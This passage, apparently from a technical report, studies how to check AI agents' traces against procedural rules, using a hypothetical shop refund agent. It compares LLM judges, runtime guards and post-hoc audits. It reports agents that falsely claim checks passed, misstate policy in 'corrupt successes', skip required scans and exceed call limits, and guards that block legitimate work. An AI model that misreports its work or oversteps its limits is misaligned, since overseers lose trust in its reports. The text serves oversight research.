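The plan-adherence judge could help with the shop's second rule because it checks whether the agent followed its plan, which an order rule can't do. It found 89% of plan-adherence errors, but only 52% of its reports matched a marked error. The judge works only if the trace contains a plan, so Jia and colleagues left out the plan judges for a coding agent and a data-analysis agent whose plans weren't visible.

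Across five runs of the same judge, agreement between scores ranged from 0.63 for plan quality to 0.93 for efficiency, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. A formal checker always gives the same verdict for the same labels, so its verdicts can differ between runs only if the labels differ.

### When the judge and the checker disagree

A formal checker and an LLM judge may test different things under the same name. Elkoussy and Perez compared two checks on answers about program code. Their rule required everything named in an answer to appear in some tool result, while an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to decide whether the trace supported every factual claim.

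The verdicts agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, which sounds reasonable. But the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the formal rule 20.9%, so both rejected most of them. Two unrelated tests with these rates would agree on

$$0.064 \times 0.209 + 0.936 \times 0.791 \approx 0.754$$

of the traces. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09.

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treated the formal rule as necessary but not sufficient. Their percentages don't fit this well, because they imply that the formal rule accepted only about 47 of the roughly 123 answers the judge accepted. If the judge had treated the rule as necessary, the rule should have accepted nearly all of them. An answer can name only things the agent retrieved and still describe them wrongly, or it can be well supported but use a name that appears in no tool result. An auditor who runs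 both tests should probably have a person read some of the traces where they disagree.

### Judges on long traces

Most of these tests used fairly short runs, and several studies from 2026 report that judges get worse as traces grow. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), existing methods found the critical error in 35–50% of short traces and in less than 15% of long ones. The paper's own method stayed above 20%. *DeFA* (October 2026) reports a better method that identified the exact faulty step in 52.7% of the traces in Who&When, a benchmark for this task, but in 17.2% of traces with 33 to 130 steps.

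Naming the exact step that broke a rule is harder than deciding whether a run broke one, so these figures don't show that judges' verdicts are equally unreliable. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of its traces, accuracy at finding the first error fell more than accuracy at rating individual steps. Frontier models generally did better than smaller open ones, but models tended to overlook small policy violations in long texts. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer-use tasks, describes a similar mistake, in which a judge may confirm that the requested output exists but overlook the action that made the run unacceptable.

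Shortening the trace may help. Jia and colleagues removed repeated messages because many of their traces were too long for the judge to read. The shop could go further and use code to select only the customer's messages, the agent's proposals and the refund calls for the judge to read when deciding whether the customer agreed. The judge would need the proposals to interpret a customer's "yes".

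## Checking after the run compared with checking before each call

An audit of the finished refund run can find that the agent emailed a text it had never scanned, but by then the customer has the email. A runtime check could have stopped the email, but it can use only the steps the agent has taken so far.

### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

Partway through a run, a rule is *violated* or *satisfied* if nothing the agent does next can change that result. Otherwise it is *open*, which is TRAC's "neither yet". In the table, every requested call counts towards the limit.

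| Rule | Refund run | When the verdict is certain |
|---|---|---|
| A scan occurs somewhere in the run. | satisfied | entry 3, the scan |
| Every text the agent sends has already come back clean. | violated | entry 5, when the agent proposes to send draft B |
| After a timeout, the agent checks the refund before requesting it again. | violated | entry 7, the second request |
| The agent makes at most 7 tool calls. | violated | entry 8, the eighth call |
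| Every refund is eventually checked. | satisfied | the end of the run |

A runtime check could have blocked the calls at entries 5, 7 and 8, because each made a violation certain. It could not have determined whether the run broke the last rule until the run ended, because the agent could still check a refund or request another.

### Safety, liveness and Schneider's result

The difference depends on whether a violation has a *bad prefix*, a beginning of a run that no continuation can repair. Elkoussy and Perez define it for a rule $\kappa$ as a prefix $\tau_{\text{pre}}$ with

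$$\forall \tau_{\text{ext}}:\ \tau_{\text{pre}} \cdot \tau_{\text{ext}} \not\models \kappa,$$

which means that the run breaks $\kappa$ whatever events $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ come next. A *safety* rule is one where every violating run has a bad prefix. Limits, prohibitions and "scan before email" are safety rules. A *liveness* rule has no bad prefixes, because a compliant continuation always exists. "Every refund is eventually checked" is a liveness rule.

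Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor can enforce only safety rules if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program. In the refund run, for example, stopping the agent after entry 6 leaves the refund unchecked, but if the monitor lets the agent continue, it may still finish without checking.

Some rules combine both kinds. Elkoussy and Perez classify their branch test, which requires a call to one tool and forbids a call to another, as a safety rule. But only the forbidden call has a bad prefix, because a missing required call isn't a certain violation until the run ends. It seems better to split such a rule, and check the prohibition before each call and the requirement after the run.

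Even a safety rule may be impossible to enforce by blocking calls, because a runtime check can use a proposed call's arguments but not its result. For example, a rule against timeouts has a bad prefix, but the harness could detect the timeout at entry 6 only after sending the refund request.

The shop can get around part of Schneider's result by treating the final answer as an event that the harness can hold back. The rule then becomes

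$$\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \to (\neg\text{answer}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{check})),$$

which forbids the agent from answering while a refund is unchecked. This is a safety rule. If the agent tries to finish too early, the harness can return its answer with a reminder to check the refund. The rule still doesn't guarantee a check, because the agent might crash, run out of calls or ignore the reminder. The harness could also call `check_refund` itself, which a monitor that can only stop the run isn't able to do.

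### The argument for checking before each call

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that companies can enforce rules that depend on an agent's earlier steps only at runtime. Instructions in the prompt make violations less likely but can't stop them. Ordinary access control can stop a call, but it typically checks only which agent is making the call and what type of action it requests. An agent allowed to read a database and send email can therefore leak the data.

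One proposal defines a function for each rule that takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed step and a record shared by all the company's agents. The function returns a violation score from 0 to 1. The shared record matters when agents together break a rule that none of them breaks alone. In a bank, for example, one agent may read confidential deal data while another trades, and the violation arises when information passes between them. Checking either agent's trace alone would miss it.

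The combined score for a proposed step is

$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the score from rule $j$. Kaptein and colleagues warn that several low scores can add up to a block that no single rule would have caused. Their example of a step limit shows how easily this could happen. Its score rises steadily and reaches 1 at the maximum. With a limit of 7, the score after five steps is 5/7. If another rule gives a mild 0.3, the combined score is $1 - \tfrac{2}{7} \times 0.7 = 0.8$. A shop that blocks at 0.8 would then stop the agent two steps early. For the shop's three rules, simple yes-or-no tests seem safer.

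The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan also belong to Kyvvu, a company whose product the paper describes. The paper's central claim is still right about prevention, since a check that runs afterwards can't stop a call that has already been made.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, give a mathematical argument against checks that ignore the history. Let $A$ be the proposed call, $H$ everything that came before it, and $p$ the probability, given both, that the call complies. A guard that knows only $A$ has to estimate this probability. If its error is the squared difference between its estimate and the truth (1 for compliant, 0 for not), the smallest average error it can achieve is

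$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid A)].$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra error from leaving out the history, which computation on the call alone cannot remove.

Suppose the agent requests a refund in 100 conversations, and the customer agreed to it in 80 of them. The calls look alike, but anyone who reads a conversation can tell whether the customer agreed. The smallest possible mean squared error is therefore zero with the history and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ without it. A guard that sees only the call and must answer yes or no is wrong 20 times if it allows all 100 refunds and 80 times if it blocks them all.

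This supports checking the whole trace over checking single calls. It doesn't favour checking at runtime over checking after the run, because an auditor also has the history. A guard that has the history may still misread it.

### PolicyGuard in practice

PolicyGuard is a language model that reads the conversation before each state-changing call, then either allows the call or blocks it and explains what is missing. Kang and colleagues tested it on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench and compared it with ToolGuard, whose guard programs don't read the conversation. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed on all four attempts.

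| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Most of PolicyGuard's gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse a request. All three agents got all of these right on all four attempts. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, the number completed on all four attempts stayed at 5 for GPT 5.4 and 6 for Gemini, and rose from 13 to 15 for Claude. ToolGuard cut Claude's number from 13 to 5 by blocking legitimate changes.

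The researchers also tested a simpler version of PolicyGuard without access to the conversation. Success on the tasks that required a change fell from 26% of runs to zero, because the guard could no longer confirm that the customer had agreed. Success on the refusal tasks rose slightly, to 99%. A guard that blocks nearly everything does well on a test of only forbidden requests, so a company should also test its guard on permitted ones.

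PolicyGuard was less effective against skipped look-ups. In tasks that required a change, the share of executed state-changing calls that lacked a required look-up fell from 14.7% to 4.2% with Claude, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% with GPT 5.4. PolicyGuard also doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so it wouldn't stop an agent from promising a refund.

### Agent-C: a guarantee with conditions

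Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which uses a logic solver in place of a second language model. Developers write rules such as "before the agent opens an order, a successful look-up must have identified its owner as this customer". A rule can also refer to the current state of a tool's data, such as the payment method recorded for an order. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

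1. It adds the call to the trace so far.
2. It translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
3. It asks the solver Z3 whether any continuation of this trace would satisfy the rules.
4. If one exists, the call goes ahead. If none exists, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and generate different text. Commercial providers don't give the access this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to their models. If the model uses up its attempts, Agent-C records an error message, which the model receives before trying again.

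Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run can still be completed within the rules before a call, it still can be after any call that Agent-C allows. They also prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. This second result holds because the solver tests whether ending the run would comply when the model stops calling tools. If it wouldn't, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error. So if the agent never checks its refund, Agent-C guarantees only that the run won't end normally, and someone still has to deal with the refund.

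The solver also checks only whether a continuation is logically possible, so it may find that a later call to `check_refund` would satisfy the rules even if that tool is out of service. The guarantee further assumes that the rules match the company's intent and that no other program changes the tools' data during the run.

On the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, a guard that blocked bad calls raised conformance to the rules from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. Perfect conformance follows from the proof, so the effect on the agents' work is more informative. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. Some of this gain may arise because the measure excludes tasks that an agent without a guard completed while breaking a rule. Still, blocking bad calls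 evidently didn't stop these agents from finishing their tasks.

### Amazon's temporal policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a runtime check of this kind in its AgentCore service, which includes a gateway between agents and their tools. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, from March 2026, describes rules that the gateway applies to each request. They are written in Cedar, a language whose rules cover one request at a time and can't describe a sequence of actions (InfoQ, 2026). In August 2026, AWS added rules about earlier actions, which it announced in *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

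The documentation page *Temporal policies* describes the new rule language, Dogwood, which extends Cedar. A condition can require that a matching event occurred within a certain time, or that something has remained true since some event. It can also count events or add up amounts. These conditions all depend on what has already happened, so they suit safety rules. The shop could allow `send_email` only if `scan_pii` had returned "clean" for the same text within the past hour, but it couldn't use such a condition to require a check after a refund.

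The gateway records a request, then either a response or an error, and a rule's result can depend on which of these it checks. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that makes an approval valid for one transfer by blocking further transfers once one has returned a *response*. If the shop copied this rule for refunds, the rule would allow the second request at entry 7, because the earlier request timed out without returning a response. A rule that counts refund *requests* for the same order would block it.

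There are several other limits:

- **Sessions.** The history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A caller can reset a count by starting a new session, so AWS warns that call limits won't stop a determined caller.
- **Time.** A condition can look back at most 24 hours.
- **Delay.** The gateway records a response shortly after the call completes. An agent that sends its email immediately after the scan may find it blocked.
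- **Coverage.** As with any gateway, calls inside the harness are missing from the history. If `scan_pii` ran there, the scan rule would block every email.

### The argument for checking afterwards

A post-hoc check has the whole trace, so it can give a final verdict on liveness rules. It can also use evidence that didn't exist during the run, such as the end-of-day payment ledger. Nobody is waiting for the verdict, so the shop has time to run several LLM judges or have a person read the doubtful cases.

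Sometimes an agent can only be checked after the run. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent operated by another company, which may supply logs but no way to intercept calls. They also note that a runtime check is a single point of failure. If it fails, the shop must either stop all its agents or let them work unchecked.

Auditors can apply a new rule to old traces if the traces contain the facts it needs. If the shop learns in October that agents edit drafts after scanning them, it can search September's runs for the same fault. AgentCore can't apply a new rule to earlier calls, even those in a session still in progress. When someone adds or updates a temporal policy, AWS ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history.

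Old traces are also useful for testing a rule before enforcing it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend this, along with a trial in which the check only logs its verdicts. AgentCore has a log-only mode for such trials. Both methods show which calls the rule would have blocked, but not what the agent would have done after a block, so the shop still needs live tests to find out whether its agents would finish their tasks.

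Checking after the run also avoids interrupting the agent. PolicyGuard blocked 44% of the state-changing calls that GPT 5.4 proposed, and on tasks that required a change, it added almost four turns to conversations that averaged about 19. Blocking can make a later audit harder too. PolicyGuard removes blocked requests from the run's record, so an auditor who reads only that record can't tell how often the agent tried to break a rule.

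A check after the run finds a violation only once the harm has happened. That may be acceptable for a wrong note in a customer's file, which the shop can correct, but much less so for an email containing someone's phone number. If the shop audits once a day, a faulty agent could also repeat the same violation all day.

### What blocking did to seven models

Elkoussy and Perez also ran AgentLTL's arithmetic tasks under two conditions in which the program blocked calls. Under *block-and-warn*, it blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Under *soft-block*, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table compares the average compliance scores under these conditions with the baseline, where the program blocked nothing.

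| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the score for five models and lowered it for the two with the highest baseline scores. The drop for Qwen3.5-397B is small and could be due to chance. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average, so better compliance with the procedure did little to improve the answers.

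Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst condition for four of the seven models, but in their scores it was the worst for only three (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi) and the best for Qwen3.5-397B. They attribute the poor results to forced endings, which leave the agent no chance to recover. The scoring probably contributes too, since a run that ends early fails the rules about steps it never reached.

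Most of the blocks came from rules about the global sequence and about arguments given in the prompt. Under the paper's definitions, a later call can still satisfy these rules, so they have no bad prefix. The program therefore seems to have blocked some calls before a violation was certain. That might be one reason two good models did worse. A company that builds its own runtime check should test whether it blocks calls too early.

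Block-and-warn would also be a poor choice for the shop's scan rule because an agent could still send the phone number on its second try, though repeated attempts were rare in the experiment.

### When stopping a run causes damage

The arithmetic tasks had no effects on the outside world, so ending a run early lost only the answer. Elkoussy and Perez warn that with real tools, stopping partway through a procedure can leave things in an inconsistent state. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes. The agent cancels the old order, and the runtime check then blocks the new one because the agent has reached its call limit. The customer now has no order, which is worse than if the agent had done nothing or had made one call too many.

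The shop could reduce this risk by checking the whole exchange before the first change. The harness would allow the cancellation only after confirming that the new shoes are in stock, the customer has agreed and enough calls remain. This works if the harness knows which calls belong together, but that is harder to know when the agent chooses its own steps.

If a violation occurs partway through anyway, the harness could undo the earlier steps or pause the run and ask an employee. It can undo a cancellation if the shop can reinstate the order, but it can't undo sending an email. Kaptein and colleagues describe a pause in which the system saves the steps so far and resumes from there once someone has decided. The pause has to be short if a customer is waiting or the shoes might sell out.

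## What a passed check does and does not establish

Suppose the shop's agent had scanned draft B, received "clean" and then sent the email. The run would pass the strictest version of the scan rule, whether the shop checked it before each call or afterwards. But the pass would mean only that the recorded events, as labelled, satisfy the rule as written. To conclude that the agent complied and that the email contained no personal data, the manager would need four further premises.

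| Premise | How it could be false in this run | How the shop could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete. | A sub-agent sent a second email under another trace identifier. | compare the trace with the mail server's log |
| The labels are correct. | The checker labelled "clean, but page 2 unreadable" as clean. | have a person label a sample of events |
| The rule captures the intent. | The manager also meant attachments, and the rule covers only the message text. | try the rule on runs that the manager has judged |
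| The step was effective. | The scanner doesn't recognise foreign phone numbers. | plant such numbers and count how many it finds |

A failed check depends on only three of these. If the record is complete, the labels are correct and the rule captures the intent, then a failed check means the agent broke the rule, even if the scanner is poor.

A false premise about the rule can do the most damage because it affects every run. Elkoussy and Perez warn that an agent gets a high compliance score for following a harmful procedure perfectly, but the score doesn't make the procedure safe.

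Even a trace that accurately records a tool's reply can mislead if the reply left something out. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compares 40 tool replies that omit a relevant disclosure with 40 clear versions that include it. In one case, a user asked how many documents from 1920 an archive held, and the search tool replied that it had found 20. Such a reply would mislead if, for example, the tool never returned more than 20 results. A verifier, a language model checking the agent's answer, accepted the answer as supported, which the study counts as a false acceptance. With the clear replies, the verifiers reversed most of their verdicts.

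### Good procedure with wrong answers, and the reverse

AgentLTL's baseline runs on the arithmetic tasks show a fairly loose connection between following the procedure and getting good results. If the connection were reliable, the shop could worry less about these premises.

| Model | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 43.3% |
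| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 55.6% |

The correlation between compliance score and answer accuracy is about 0.46, which could easily be chance with seven models. Qwen3-Next had the second-highest compliance score but gave the wrong answer more than half the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored much lower on compliance and was nearly always right.

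Part of the reason is that the score gives partial credit, while an answer counts as correct only if it is exactly the right integer. Qwen3-Next satisfied 94.4% of the rules on exact arguments. At that rate, if a task needs 15 correct arguments and errors are independent, an agent gets them all right only 42% of the time. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only slightly better on arguments, at 96.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-Next also failed 14% of the branching rules, against 5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a wrong branch usually ruins the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost most of its points for making calls in the wrong order, which may often have been harmless.

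For the questions about program code, the rule required everything named in an answer to appear in some tool result. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B answered about half the questions correctly, and every one of those correct answers broke the rule. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B satisfied the rule in 52% of its runs, but only about one in 15 of those answers was correct, compared with about one in six of the answers that broke it. Some of the passing answers were refusals, which may explain the difference.

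The rule is still useful. With the default prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 52% on the most popular code repositories to 24% on the least popular. A model that answers from memory does well as long as it has seen the code often in training, so its correct answers are poor evidence of how it will do on a company's private code. The study can't fully separate the effect of popularity from those of size and complexity, but one would expect accuracy to be lower on less popular repositories.

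### Successes with a fault in the procedure

For *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempt the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench four times each, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged each run on six requirements:

- the agent's actions followed the policy;
- its statements about the policy were true;
- it had really done what it claimed to have done;
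- it reported data from the tools correctly;
- it respected the customer's stated wishes;
- it answered the customer's direct questions.

A success counted as *corrupt* if the run broke at least one of these.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: successful runs | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail: successful runs without a fault | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline: successful runs | 60% | 48% | 40% |
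| Airline: successful runs without a fault | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| Retail: tasks successful on all four attempts | 58% | 31% | 46% |
| Retail: the same, without a fault | 24% | 4% | 3% |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes and 78% of Mistral's in the airline tasks were corrupt. Mistral ranks above Kimi in retail only if one counts the runs with faults.

Human reviewers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 94–95% of them, depending on the model. They didn't look for faults the judge had missed, so the true shares of corrupt successes may be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and if it tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes, that could explain part of its lead over the other two models.

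A check of tool calls alone can miss false statements about the policy or the data, which made up 65% of Kimi's faults, 55% of Mistral's and 35% of GPT-5's in the airline tasks. An agent could scan the right draft, pay the right refund, pass all the shop's rules, and still tell the customer that the shop never refunds shipping when it does.

On the other hand, some corrupt successes are probably trivial, because the measure treats all faults alike. Sharma and colleagues found 723 procedural violations in Claude's runs with a perfect outcome score. Of these, 449 broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, the same rule that dominated ContrAgent's count. In another 11, Claude did a sum itself when the policy required a calculator tool. The example they give, \$248 + \$259 = \$507, is correct.

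### Testing the control and testing the figures

Financial auditors test procedures and results separately. A *test of controls* checks whether a safeguard operated, for example whether a manager approved each large payment. A *substantive test* checks the figures themselves, for example by comparing recorded payments with invoices and bank statements. Both are necessary because a manager can approve a false invoice, and a clerk can record the right amount without anyone's approval. International auditing standards require some substantive testing of every material class of transactions, even if the controls worked well. Under the same standards, finding no errors in the figures isn't evidence that the controls worked.

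The shop's scan rule tests a control. The matching substantive test is for a person to read a sample of the sent emails and look for personal data. If the person finds some in an email that passed the scan rule, at least one of the four premises is false. Even if the person finds none, the agent may have skipped the scan in some of those runs, and the emails just happened to contain no personal data.

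### Verification steps that find little

The fourth premise, that the step was effective, is the most doubtful for the shop's "verify" step. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands. For each run, language models located the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands up to that point and ran the official tests, which showed whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it.

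The agents checked 99.5% of these solutions, so almost every run would have passed a rule that required a check after the work. But the checks found an error in only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they found. Of the solutions that passed the agent's own check, 52% were correct.

Judging from the averages, roughly 31% of the first solutions were correct, so a pass raised the probability that a solution was correct from about 31% to 52%. The share of correct solutions also rose by 25 percentage points between the first solution and the final one. A passed "verify" rule is therefore some evidence of a good result, but much weaker evidence than the rule's name suggests.

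*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines one kind of verification, the test files that coding agents write while repairing software. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of 500 tasks and solved 71.8% of the tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Comparing different models doesn't show much by itself, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The agents started or stopped writing them on 37–93% of tasks, depending on the model, but the number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

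A rule such as "write a test before finishing" would have changed the traces substantially but barely affected the results. The test files the agents wrote contained more statements that print values than statements that check a condition. Printed values can help an agent that reads them carefully, so these tests may still have been useful. The agents could also have run the project's existing tests, which the study didn't count as new.

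Other agents run a check and then act against its result. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of long written instructions, lists this as one of four common patterns in failed runs. In one failed run, the agent rechecked who had approved a request and concluded that it was the finance controller, although the account belonged to a junior analyst. In nearly every failed run, the agent also ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. *AgentLens* (2026) summarises 32 reviews of coding runs. In at least 10 of them, the agent had failed to verify its work properly, for example by claiming that all checks had passed when some had failed, or by running narrower checks than the user had asked for.

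A trace check can catch the crudest of these cases. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that booked a trip, claimed to see the reservation page without taking a snapshot of it, and then entered both flights in the user's calendar as confirmed. A rule requiring a snapshot before the calendar entries would have caught this error, but it would not have caught an agent that took the snapshot and misread it.

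### Changing a reply to see whether the agent reacts

To find out whether the agent would have stopped at a bad scan, the shop has to change the scanner's reply and run the agent again. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, present a tool for tests of this kind. Applied to the refund run, the method would work as follows:

1. Run the agent once and save every tool reply.
2. Run it again on the same request with the saved replies, but change the reply to `scan_pii` from "clean" to "phone number found".
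3. If the agent now makes a call that has no saved reply, send the call to the real tool. The shop should use a test copy of its systems here, since the agent might pay a real refund.
4. Compare the two runs from the changed reply onwards.

If the agent removes the number or asks an employee, the scan probably influenced it, but if it sends the same text anyway, the scan had no effect on the message. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so the shop should repeat both versions, perhaps 20 times each. It should also confirm that the altered reply reached the agent. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) counts a run in its altered search tests only if the tool's output contained the changed value, because the presence of a call doesn't establish that.

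Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations in 120 scenarios, each with one altered reply. The best passed 105 and the worst 77. The agents mostly coped with visible faults such as error messages, but passed slightly less than half of the scenarios in which the reply looked normal but was outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. When the researchers replaced India's current population with the figure from the 2011 census, three of the five reported the old figure as current, although the reply included the year. An agent that stops when the scanner reports a phone number might still treat an empty reply as "clean", so the shop should test both cases.

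The largest effects come from a study of models that answer questions about pictures and can call a tool to zoom in. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced every enlarged section the model asked for with a random section of the same picture. The table shows accuracy on one of their five benchmarks.

| Model | Section the model asked for | Random section |
|---|---|---|
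| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% |

A rule that required a zoom before the answer would treat runs by DeepEyes and Mini-o3 alike. But DeepEyes did just as well when given useless sections, and also with no tool at all (83.3%). The zoom calls in its traces made almost no difference to its accuracy.

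Altered-reply tests can mislead in either direction. An unchanged answer can be reasonable if the model could already see the answer in the full picture, and more than a third of DeepEyes's calls came when it already strongly favoured the correct option. A large drop in accuracy can overstate how well a model uses the tool. Mini-o3 often noticed that the section was wrong, asked repeatedly, and reached its call limit in 85% of runs. When the researchers forced the models to answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

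*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the same idea to the agent's written reasoning. It replaces one step with a contradictory thought, lets the agent continue, and compares the final answers. A similar test could help check the shop's planning rule. If the agent acts the same way after someone replaces its plan with a different one, it wasn't following the plan.

### Requirements that concern several runs

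Equal treatment of customers, like the property an altered-reply test checks, can be judged only by comparing runs. Suppose two customers ask for the same refund for the same reason, and the agent pays one and sends the other a form to fill in. Each trace can satisfy every rule the shop has, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the traces.

Fred Schneider, who proved the result about enforceable rules, and Michael Clarkson named such requirements *hyperproperties*. An ordinary rule sorts single traces into good and bad, and an agent satisfies it if all its possible traces are good. A hyperproperty applies to the whole set of traces $T$ that the agent can produce. Equal treatment could be written as

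$$\forall \tau_1, \tau_2 \in T:\ \text{case}(\tau_1) = \text{case}(\tau_2)\ \to\ \text{decision}(\tau_1) = \text{decision}(\tau_2),$$

where "case" covers the facts that ought to matter, such as the amount and the reason, and leaves out the customer's name.

AgentLTL can't express hyperproperties, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge. Their example is parallel tool calls that must not interfere with each other. Secrecy is often a hyperproperty too, because showing that a customer's health data had no influence on a decision requires comparing runs that differ only in the health data.

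The strict formula is too demanding for an LLM agent, which may decide differently when the same customer asks twice. It makes more sense to compare how often the agent pays under different names. The shop could send 100 simulated requests under one name and 100 identical ones under another. If the agent pays 90 and 70 of them, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. A gap between 90 and 86 would arise by chance more than a third of the time, and the shop would need many more requests to tell whether the name affects the agent's decisions.

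### From many clean traces to a violation rate

Most of the shop's rules concern one run at a time, but the shop also wants to know how often future runs will break them. If the true violation rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

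| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 300 runs show no violations, the true violation rate is unlikely to be much above 1%. At 10,000 refunds a month, a 1% rate would still mean 100 violations a month. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

The number $n$ should count only runs in which the rule applied. If the agent sent an email in 60 of the 300 runs, the bound for the scan rule is 4.9%. The bound also rises if the checker misses violations. If it detects only three-quarters of them, 300 clean verdicts give a bound of about 1.3%.

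Traces from repeated runs of the same request may not be independent. Running 30 requests ten times each yields 300 traces, but if the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the request, those traces provide little more information than 30 independent ones would.

The bound also holds only for runs like those sampled. It no longer applies if the shop changes the model, the prompt or a tool, and a bound based on ordinary customers doesn't apply to people trying to trick the agent. A random sample of September's runs is good evidence about that month, but whether it is good evidence about December depends on what has changed, including customers' messages, which may be very different before Christmas.

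### Training an agent on its compliance score

A company that can score traces automatically may be tempted to train its agent on the score. Elkoussy and Perez did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Half of the reward was the compliance score, a quarter depended on the answer, and a quarter on how close the trace was to a correct one. They trained it on 300 tasks from 15 simplified templates.

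| Test tasks | Compliance before and after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new values (83) | 0.564, 0.850 | 4.8%, 67.5% |
| Trained patterns with optional extra calls (100) | 0.619, 0.769 | 12.0%, 46.0% |
| Patterns left out of training (39) | 0.628, 0.803 | 7.7%, 46.2% |
| Trained patterns with new tool names (39) | 0.647, 0.772 | 23.1%, 61.5% |
| Full benchmark (360) | 0.562, 0.775 | 13.4%, 57.2% |

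Elkoussy and Perez argue that the model did not merely memorise sequences of calls, because it also improved on patterns and tool names it had never seen in training. This is good evidence against memorisation, although the numbers for unseen patterns are small, with correct answers rising from 3 to 18. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model had been looping and breaking order rules, so part of the gain on that benchmark came from stopping sooner.

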